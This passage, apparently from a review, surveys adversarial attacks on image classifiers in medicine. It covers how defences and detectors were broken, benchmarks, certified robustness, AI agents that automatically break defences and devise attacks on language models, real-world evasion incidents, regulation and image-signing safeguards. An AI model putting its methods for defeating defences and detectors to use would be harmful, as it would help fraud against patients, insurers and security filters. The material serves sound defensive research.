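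Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs that a defence may be hiding its gradients: a single-step attack beats one with many steps, an attacker without access to the model beats one with full access, random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses, allowing larger changes to the input does not help the attacker, or an attack with no limit on those changes sometimes fails. Researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of these signs as sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the signs do not cover every case, particularly for defences that add random noise.

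By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most added no robustness. The researchers picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, but they reported every defence they picked.

One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the $k$ largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. If a layer contains 5.0 and 4.9 and keeps one value, a slight change to the image can make the second value larger and send a completely different signal to the next layer. The output then changes so abruptly that its gradient is a poor guide to how an attacker should alter the image. For losses that are hard to differentiate, Tramèr and colleagues sometimes used attacks that need only the classifier's scores or labels.

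Their attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. The original evaluations had often reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defence without changing it to fit the new one. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, so the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### Detectors and purification

A detector is meant to identify and reject altered inputs. One well-known method, feature squeezing, simplifies the image, for instance by reducing its number of colours, and flags the input if the classifier's output changes too much. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes adaptive attacks that defeated feature squeezing with small perturbations. The attacks also defeated a group of detectors, which was not much harder to evade than its individual members.

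Detectors often check for unusual values inside the network. Tramèr and colleagues got past many of them by picking a genuine image from another class and altering the input until its internal features matched those of that image, which left few unusual values to detect. Yao and colleagues used a similar idea against detectors for medical images.

Purification tries to remove the perturbation before classification. The newest versions add noise to the image, then remove the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, describes tests by Kassis and colleagues in which this defence failed. Earlier evaluations had computed the gradient through the diffusion model incorrectly and had tried too few random draws. The defence also failed when the image was purified several times and classified by majority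 vote.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every defence takes expert time, and the results are hard to compare. AutoAttack instead runs the same four attacks on every model, with no settings to adjust:

- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises the cross-entropy loss.
- **APGD-DLR** runs the same search with a loss based on the gaps between scores.
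- **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, as DeepFool does.
- **Square Attack** changes randomly placed squares and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so hiding them does not stop it.

The loss in APGD-DLR is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For the chest X-ray with scores of 3, 1 and 0, it is −2/3. If a defence multiplied all the scores by ten, the probability of "normal" would be almost exactly 1 and the cross-entropy gradient would nearly vanish. The DLR loss would still be −2/3, because the factor of ten cancels.

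A single attack can overestimate the accuracy of even a genuinely robust model. In an example from *RobustBench*, the software behind the public ranking, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a robust CIFAR-10 model on 50 images. Ordinary PGD left it with 58% accuracy. APGD-CE lowered this to 54%, and APGD-DLR then fooled the model on one more image, leaving 52%. According to Talluri, AutoAttack's inventors re-tested more than 50 defended models and found lower accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

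Talluri mentions a later attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 models. Scionis and colleagues point out that a model can score highly because its defence is strong or because the attack is weak, and AutoAttack provides no way to distinguish the two.

RobustBench reduces this risk by restricting which classifiers it accepts. They must generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and contain no optimisation loop. These rules exclude most of the tricks that Athalye and colleagues exposed. RobustBench also invites adaptive attacks from outsiders and aims to list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each classifier.

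### How robust the best models are

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255. An attacker with full access to the model could therefore still make it misclassify about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. An ordinary network in RobustBench's table has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

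The 75.28% comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which suppressed small variations in the internal values of an adversarially trained network. The table that comes with RobustBench's software lists the same model at 73.10% and ranks it second, behind a model with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. The table includes no explanation for the lower figure, but a stronger attack may have produced it, since suppressing small variations can also weaken the gradient. If so, the method slightly reduced the robustness of the kind of network it was meant to improve.

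Progress has been steady but slow. The best robust accuracy in RobustBench's table was 65.87% for models from 2020, 71.07% for those from 2023 and 73.71% for those from 2024. The newest CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison also date from 2024.

Robustness costs clean accuracy on every benchmark:

| Benchmark and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Points behind the best ordinary model | Points behind a similar ordinary model |
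|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. The last column is the fairer measure of how much adversarial training lowers performance, because the best ordinary models also have better designs and often more training data. It is still approximate, because for about half the models Bunzel had no figure for an ordinary network of exactly the same design and used the figure for a related design.

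Whether the robust model is the better choice depends on how often attacks happen. If the ordinary model in the first row of the table gets every attacked image wrong, the robust model loses 7.6 points on normal images and gains 53.4 on attacked ones. It therefore makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about one image in eight. The threshold is about one in fourteen when the most robust model is compared with the best ordinary one. This calculation counts all errors equally, which favours the ordinary model because an attacker can choose which patient to harm and which wrong diagnosis to cause.

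The protection also extends little beyond the budget used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that training on $L_\infty$ perturbations gives only limited robustness to other kinds. Talluri describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. Even models that did better on average were less accurate than random guessing under their most damaging attack.

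### Certificates

A new attack can lower any of these robust accuracies. Randomised smoothing, which Talluri credits to Cohen and colleagues, offers a guarantee instead. The system makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each one, classifies them all and outputs the most common label. Suppose the winning class has a probability of at least $p_A$ on a noisy copy, and every other class has at most $p_B$. Then no perturbation with an $L_2$ size below

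$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the winner. As before, $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations on the bell curve. A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but after a small shift the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can't change by much.

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. On a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, this radius covers a change of about 3 brightness levels to every value. It does not cover the usual limit of 8 levels, which allows a change with an $L_2$ size of up to 1.74. Reaching 1.74 with the same noise would require $p_A$ above 99.9%. More noise would also increase the radius, but it makes the picture harder to classify.

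The system has to estimate $p_A$ from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. A radius of 1.74 would take more than 25,000 copies of a single picture, even if they all got the same label.

A certified label can still be wrong, because the certificate covers only whether the label changes. It also applies only to perturbations smaller than the radius. A sticker that changes 100 colour pixels by half the brightness range has an $L_2$ size of 8.7, far outside the radius. Other methods try to prove robustness by analysing the network itself, but the software that does this can have bugs. Talluri cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verification programs.

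### Medical tests

In several medical experiments, adversarial training protected tissue-slide classifiers far better than a change of architecture did. In a newer test, *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked software that helps hospitals choose settings for CT scanners. The software is a network that imitates people judging image quality. It looks at scans of a plastic test object, rates from 0 to 3 how confident a person would be that a faint insert is present, and marks where the insert is. Hospitals could use such ratings to find the lowest radiation dose that still gives a usable image. An attack that raised the ratings could make a dose look adequate when it is too low to show small lesions in patients.

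FGSM changed up to 75% of the ratings with perturbations that people could not see. It succeeded against the location about 25% of the time with small perturbations and 42% with moderate ones. The Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded about half the time on both tasks. After adversarial training, its success rate against the ratings fell to 7%, or to 13% when the training also covered the location. The training did not worsen the network's normal performance.

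The 7% probably overstates the protection. The Carlini and Wagner attack has no fixed budget and reached 100% on undefended ImageNet classifiers, so its 50% success rate on an undefended network here suggests that something was limiting the attack. It also did worse than a single step of FGSM on the ratings, which resembles one of the warning signs of hidden gradients. One possible cause is that the network outputs a continuous score, which the researchers had to convert into four artificial class scores for the attack. The 75% also calls for some caution, because a shift from "probably present" to "certainly present" counts as a success.

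Other researchers doubt that the worst case is the right thing to measure in medicine. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, propose measuring how likely the classifier is to stay correct under a random disturbance $\delta$ of limited size:

$$R(x, \gamma) = P\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big), \qquad \|\delta\| \le \gamma$$

In one test, two ResNets classified images of colorectal tissue with common flaws such as blur and changes in brightness. The smaller network classified 90.68% of the clean images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 66.03% on images that were out of focus and 40.20% on images with motion blur. The larger network was more accurate on clean images but hardly better on those with motion blur, at 40.74%.

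Blurred images are surely far more common in hospitals than adversarial ones, which is a good reason to test for both but not to replace one test with the other. A classifier that is right for 999 of 1,000 random disturbances scores 0.999, but an attacker with the gradient can use it to find the one that causes an error. The researchers did not run gradient attacks, so their results do not show how far the two measures differ on the same images.

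Defending a classifier against attacks can also make it less accurate on pictures with some ordinary flaws. In an example by Croce and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier without adversarial training was right on 74.4% of pictures with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained ones were right on between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training did help on average across many kinds of flaw.

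### AI agents as attackers and auditors

Attacking an undefended classifier takes little skill if the attacker has the weights, since public software libraries contain ready-made attacks. Defeating a new defence used to require a specialist. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of that work AI agents could do. The agents were given the code of 51 defences from real research projects and 24 simplified ones written as teaching exercises. A defence counted as broken if an agent cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its value on unaltered inputs. Together, the agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%.

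An earlier version of the study, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), shows where the agents got stuck. Each agent had to get the defended classifier running in a suitable form, make it differentiable, try FGSM and then extend the attack to PGD. The agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Many failures therefore had more to do with messy or outdated software than with the strength of the defence. The researchers had similar trouble and could not run most of the published code they tried. Successful attacks were cheap, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

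These tests date from 2025, and current agents would probably break more defences. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have since built on a library of earlier methods to devise white-box attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 existing ones. Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated still holds for a fixed program such as AutoAttack, but no longer for software that can read a defence's code and write an attack to fit it.

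The same ability could help hospitals that have no security specialists. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) asked three models to audit classifiers that predict breast cancer from cell measurements or death in intensive care from vital signs. The audit included FGSM, a search for the decision boundary, a privacy attack and a check of the predicted probabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs correctly, at about $0.67 and $0.44 per run. GPT-4o completed 11 of 18, at $1.50 per run. FGSM reduced the AUROC of the simplest breast cancer classifier from above 0.99 to almost zero.

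The agents had pseudocode for every step and passed by matching reference values, so the experiment tested whether they could follow an audit plan rather than whether the plan was good. The plan was weak at testing the classifiers made of decision trees. These have no gradient, so the audit took its FGSM directions from a simple surrogate model. The adversarially trained tree models received perfect FGSM scores, but Eniolade acknowledges that this may mean only that the surrogate's directions were useless. If so, an agent could carry out the audit flawlessly and still certify a vulnerable model as safe.

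With agents, attackers mostly no longer need to know the mathematics or write the code, but they still need a model to attack and a way to deliver the altered scan.

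## What has been seen in deployed systems: incidents, surveys and official rules

Delivering an altered scan is easy at some points in a hospital's systems and nearly impossible at others. Someone might want to raise the pneumonia probability that the classifier gave the chest X-ray from 0.11 to above 0.5. The scanner writes the X-ray to a file and sends it to the hospital's image archive. Preprocessing software fetches the file, crops and resizes the image, and passes it to the classifier. The probability then goes to a worklist, which moves likely pneumonia cases up the radiologist's queue, or to an insurer whose rules allow payment for treatment only if the classifier confirms the diagnosis.

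| Point | Who could interfere | Access they need | Simpler fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Radiographer, service engineer | The machine or its maintenance software | X-ray someone else under the patient's name |
| Image archive | Administrator, intruder with a stolen login | Permission to overwrite stored files | Swap in another patient's X-ray |
| Preprocessing | Software supplier, IT staff | The server that prepares images | Feed it a different file |
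| Classifier | Software supplier, intruder | The server that runs the model | Replace the output, 0.11, with 0.57 |
| Worklist | Hospital staff, intruder | Permission to edit entries | Change the priority or edit the report |
| Payment rule | The clinic that sends the claim | None beyond its normal role | Send a sicker patient's X-ray |

At most of these points, anyone able to add a perturbation could get the same result with less work. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue that changing a cancer diagnosis by altering the image undetected takes far more effort than altering the medical record. The simpler frauds leave more evidence, though. An edited report contradicts the image, and a swapped X-ray does not match the patient's earlier ones. A wrong output caused by a faint perturbation looks like an ordinary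 classifier error.

A gradient attack makes most sense in the case of the payment rule, because the clinic already holds the file and is supposed to send it. The clinic doesn't have to break into any system and needs only a surrogate model close enough to the insurer's.

### Motives in medicine, and a reply

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) also focused on billing when they argued, in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, that such attacks should be expected in medicine. US insurers process billions of claims a year and increasingly use machine learning to look for fraud. Some providers already adjust their claims by upcoding (billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed) or by exaggerating how long a patient was under anaesthesia. Finlayson and colleagues put medical fraud as a whole at $250 billion. They had found no sophisticated adversarial attacks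 in health care, but argued that the motive for them already existed.

They expect fraud to escalate as insurers add checks. If an insurer pays for removing a mole only when a classifier classifies it as melanoma, a dishonest clinic might first send pictures of other patients' moles. Once the insurer checks that each picture belongs to the right patient, the clinic has a reason to perturb the real patient's picture. Drug companies could face a similar temptation if regulators let an algorithm measure a trial's results, since a company could perturb only the images taken after treatment.

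The technical half of the argument comes from the same group's 2018 experiments. It rests on standard imaging conditions and shared architectures. As Zbrzezny and Grzybowski summarise the latter point, most of the best published methods in medical imaging have the same basic structure, so one attack may work on several systems. The transfer experiments by Bortsova and colleagues support this only partly, because the surrogate's pretraining mattered as well as its architecture.

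Some manipulation is harder to condemn. Finlayson and colleagues describe advice on the Endocrine Society's website not to bill for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity, because insurers tend to reject that combination. The advice is to bill instead for the syndrome's component diseases, such as high blood pressure, so every code submitted is still true. The researchers also imagine a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid and types phrases chosen to get the prescription past an insurer's risk model.

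In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, the writer Tom Slee (2019) replied that cases like these are common and often useful. He defines a workaround as an input designed to make a model correct a mistake, the reverse of an adversarial example. Welfare caseworkers in Ontario, for instance, learned to enter clients' details so that an automated system reached decisions closer to their own reading of clients' needs and the law. Researchers in a laboratory can tell the two apart by the known label, but in a clinic often nobody knows the true answer. In that case, a doctor correcting an error and a doctor committing fraud are both changing an input to get the output they want.

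Slee also objects that treating the provider as the attacker takes the insurer's side. He quotes a suggestion that some insurers routinely refuse treatments they cover, knowing that not every patient will appeal. His objection is strong for billing codes and clinical notes, where choosing words is part of the doctor's job, but much weaker for perturbed pixels. A doctor who disagrees with a classifier can say so in the report or appeal, and a hidden change to the image would also mislead the next doctor's software.

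### Incident records and phishing pages

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for real attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. A keyword search is a crude test, since a journalist describing a fooled classifier might use neither term.

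Their other, better source was a security company, which gave them data from a commercial detector of phishing pages. These pages imitate real login pages to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers, for example to recognise company logos. In July 2022 it gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most targeted sites. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that could plausibly be adversarial examples, then examined how each one worked. Attackers had blurred the logo on 23 pages, cropped it on 20 and left out the company name on 16. These tricks have been around for decades and don't require computing a gradient.

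However, the sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A good gradient attack makes a classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence, so a page that used one would have passed without review. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not rule out the use of gradients even for the 100 pages they examined, because a blurred logo looks the same whether the attacker found the change by guessing or by computing gradients.

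A 2021 contest suggests why attackers might not bother with gradient-based attacks. Contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The detectors returned a probability for every query, which is what an attacker needs to estimate a gradient. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winning pair used 320 queries over 42 days, while the third-place contestant used 608 but finished in 12 days. Both relied on their knowledge of how web pages work.

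A large platform can be harder to probe than those detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's defence against spam as four layers, which look in turn for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, abnormal behaviour and forbidden content. The deep networks that researchers usually attack are mostly in the last layer. A spammer whose post disappears cannot tell which layer caught it, and the same post may get a different response the next time.

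More recent records show the same pattern. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new search. The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) describes a successful campaign discovered by the security company Barracuda. The attackers used language models to produce emails in bulk and hid harmless text in them to get past AI filters, much as spammers did with the good word attack twenty years earlier.

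### What practitioners report

Companies may know of attacks that never reach a public database. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning, about 13% of them in health care. Of all respondents, 17.3% said that someone or something had circumvented one of their AI systems. When asked for details, most described data breaches or other ordinary security problems, or gave no specifics. Only three described evasion. Two of them reported image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which they doubted were deliberate, and the third reported job seekers spamming a system to improve their chances.

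Respondents who considered evasion irrelevant to their work mostly said that an attacker could not access the inputs, that the attack made no sense for their application, or that nobody would have a motive to attack.

A larger survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), asked 271 practitioners what access outsiders had. In 4.1% of cases, outsiders could both read the model and submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires. In another 34.6%, they could submit inputs without access to the model. Query limits tended towards extremes: 36.5% of respondents allowed no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that most of the black-box attacks in the comparison needed.

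These figures cover only public access, so they exclude access by employees and clients. In the X-ray example, nearly everyone who could interfere is an employee or a client.

The same researchers later collected 32 AI security incidents in *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024). Many resulted from neglect of ordinary security and privacy practices, and the published accounts usually had too little detail to work out the attacker's motive.

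### Gmail's malware scanner and a Chinese tax office

The clearest gradient-based attack on a working system was an authorised test. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify the type of each attached file, so that it can send the file to a scanner designed for that type. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika instead of the scanners. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for a Windows program, the PDF goes to a scanner that is not designed to detect malicious PDFs.

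Google had published Magika, and the version in Gmail used the same weights, so the researchers had full access to the model without breaking in. Their attack, which resembles HotFlip, uses the gradient to list promising replacements for individual bytes, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases. With Gmail's permission, they also got malware samples past the whole detection system, though they present this as a proof of concept and measured success rates mainly on Magika.

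Google has since deployed a defended version, against which even a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds only 20% of the time. Attackers can change more than 50 bytes, however. Nasr and colleagues point out that nobody looks at the bytes of a file, so malware with 1,000 altered bytes is just as useful if it still runs.

Criminals have also stolen large sums by fooling classifiers, with no reported use of gradients. Raff and colleagues describe a fraud against a Chinese government tax system that used face recognition to approve invoices. The attackers used deepfake software to animate stolen photographs so that the faces seemed to respond, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggest that registering people in person and issuing them cryptographic keys would have prevented much of the fraud.

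They reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from a public list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. Several were academic demonstrations or weaknesses that outsiders had reported to the company affected. In one, someone built a copy of Proofpoint's spam filter from information the filter left in emails, then used the copy to find messages that the original would let through. This was a surrogate attack on a commercial product, but the other parts of Proofpoint's detection system remained in place.

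### Rare or undetected

As of late 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a criminal using gradients to fool a deployed classifier. Nasr and colleagues, who include some of the best-known researchers on these attacks, write more cautiously of "very few cases". They give the usual explanation that an adversarial example is rarely the easiest way for attackers to get what they want.

The other possibility is that such attacks happen and nobody notices. A classifier with 90% accuracy makes about 1,000 mistakes on 10,000 X-rays. Ten successful attacks would raise that to about 1,010, and without the original files nobody could tell the ten from the rest. Incident databases would not help much. The AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents by March 2026, but its fields for the attacker's intent and the type of failure are optional, and contributors fill them in inconsistently, according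 to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *Position* (2024) proposes a standard format for reporting AI security incidents to close this kind of gap.

The phishing data also cannot establish whether real attackers compute gradients. Even if the researchers could have recognised every page made with gradients and found none among 100, such pages could still have made up 3% of the group they sampled from. In a 2023 talk about the study, Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

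Rarity is still the better explanation for why so few cases are reported in spam and phishing, because companies in those fields inspect huge numbers of attacks and keep finding simple tricks that work. The absence of medical cases is less informative, because few hospitals have any way of noticing one. Raff and colleagues give a reason to expect few: criminals who attack hospitals currently rely on ransomware, which makes more money for less effort.

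### The CERT/CC advisory

CERT/CC usually publishes notes about flaws in particular products, but its note of 19 March 2020 covers every neural network classifier trained by gradient descent. CERT/CC described the problem as "a vulnerability in the algorithm". It notified no vendors and left the severity score blank because there was no specific product to score.

The evidence does not support the claim that gradient descent is the source of the vulnerability. One sentence in the note describes gradient descent as how a network classifies an input, but networks use it only in training. Wiedeman and Wang point out that other machine learning methods are vulnerable too. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and untrained random networks are clear examples. Gradient descent can also produce a network without the vulnerability, as it did on the two-spheres task.

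CERT/CC also states that an attacker can change the label with a perturbation smaller than "some arbitrary" ε. If this means any ε, however small, it is false. In the linear model with weights 2, −3 and 1, the original score was 0.8, and moving every input by ε lowers it by at most 6ε. No perturbation below 0.8/6, or about 0.13, can change the answer. More generally, if the winning class leads by $m$ and the lead can shrink by at most $K$ for each unit of perturbation, the attacker needs

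$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{m}{K}.$$

In a deep network $K$ can be very large, so this minimum may be far below one brightness level, but it is not zero. Randomised smoothing certifies a radius of the same kind for networks trained by gradient descent. If "some arbitrary" instead means any limit the attacker chooses, the statement is nearly trivial, because a large enough limit lets the attacker replace the whole picture.

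CERT/CC's practical advice has remained more useful than the definition. It recommended adversarial training, testing against known attacks, and ordinary layers of security around the model. It also warned that preprocessing the input or hiding the gradient fails against an attacker who knows about the defence, and later tests confirmed this.

### Current rules

NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives developers and regulators common names for attacks and defences. It is voluntary and sets no minimum level of robustness for products.

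The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a diagnostic classifier can be sold as a medical device. Since 2023, the law has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists model evasion among the threats manufacturers should consider. Plans for issuing patches are better suited to bugs in code than to adversarial examples, because no known patch makes a classifier immune to them.

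Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their use. Where appropriate, their security must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to "adversarial examples or model evasion". The article doesn't specify a perturbation budget, an attack to test against or a minimum accuracy, so a manufacturer couldn't tell from it whether 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 would be enough.

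These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, the category in which the Act placed medical devices.

### Safeguards outside the model

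Finlayson and colleagues suggested hashing each image at the moment of capture, a defence that requires no change to the classifier. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bits. Before the classifier runs, software computes the hash again and compares it with the original. Changing one pixel by one level changes about half of the bits, so the comparison detects even a perturbation too faint to see.

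An attacker who can replace both the image and its stored hash defeats this check. The scanner can prevent that by signing the hash with a secret key $k$, together with the patient's identity and the time:

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_k\big(H(\text{image, patient, time})\big)$$

The signature now also exposes a swapped X-ray, because the patient's identity no longer matches. When the clinic itself is suspected of tampering, the key must be stored inside the scanner, where staff cannot use it to sign altered files.

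Hashing does not protect against changes made before capture, such as a sticker on the skin or the wrong person in front of the scanner, or against later edits to the worklist. Slee objects that hashing would also block workarounds and reduce doctors to supervised data entry. This seems overstated for images, since doctors could still take another picture, write a note or contest the result.

Legitimate processing is a more practical difficulty, because cropping or compressing an X-ray changes its hash just as tampering does. To handle this, each program can sign a provenance record stating which file it received, what it did and which file it produced. The hospital can then follow the chain back to the scanner and repeat any step that looks wrong. This exposes an unexplained edit between two steps, but not an edit made by a program that an intruder already controls.

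Independent processing helps with that case. The scanner sends its original file by a separate route to another computer, which prepares the image with different software and runs a different classifier. If someone tampers with the image on one route, the two outputs may disagree, and a person can look at the original. If the image was altered before the routes split, both classifiers receive the altered version, and the second helps only if the attack does not transfer to it. The second classifier should therefore differ from the first in pretraining as well as architecture.

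Raff and colleagues also recommend thoroughly checking a random sample of decisions, which gives an upper limit on how common attacks are likely to be. If auditors examine 300 randomly chosen X-rays and find none altered, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the X-rays were altered. This assumes the auditors would recognise an altered X-ray. To detect a change of one or two brightness levels, they would need to compare the file with a trusted original or its hash.
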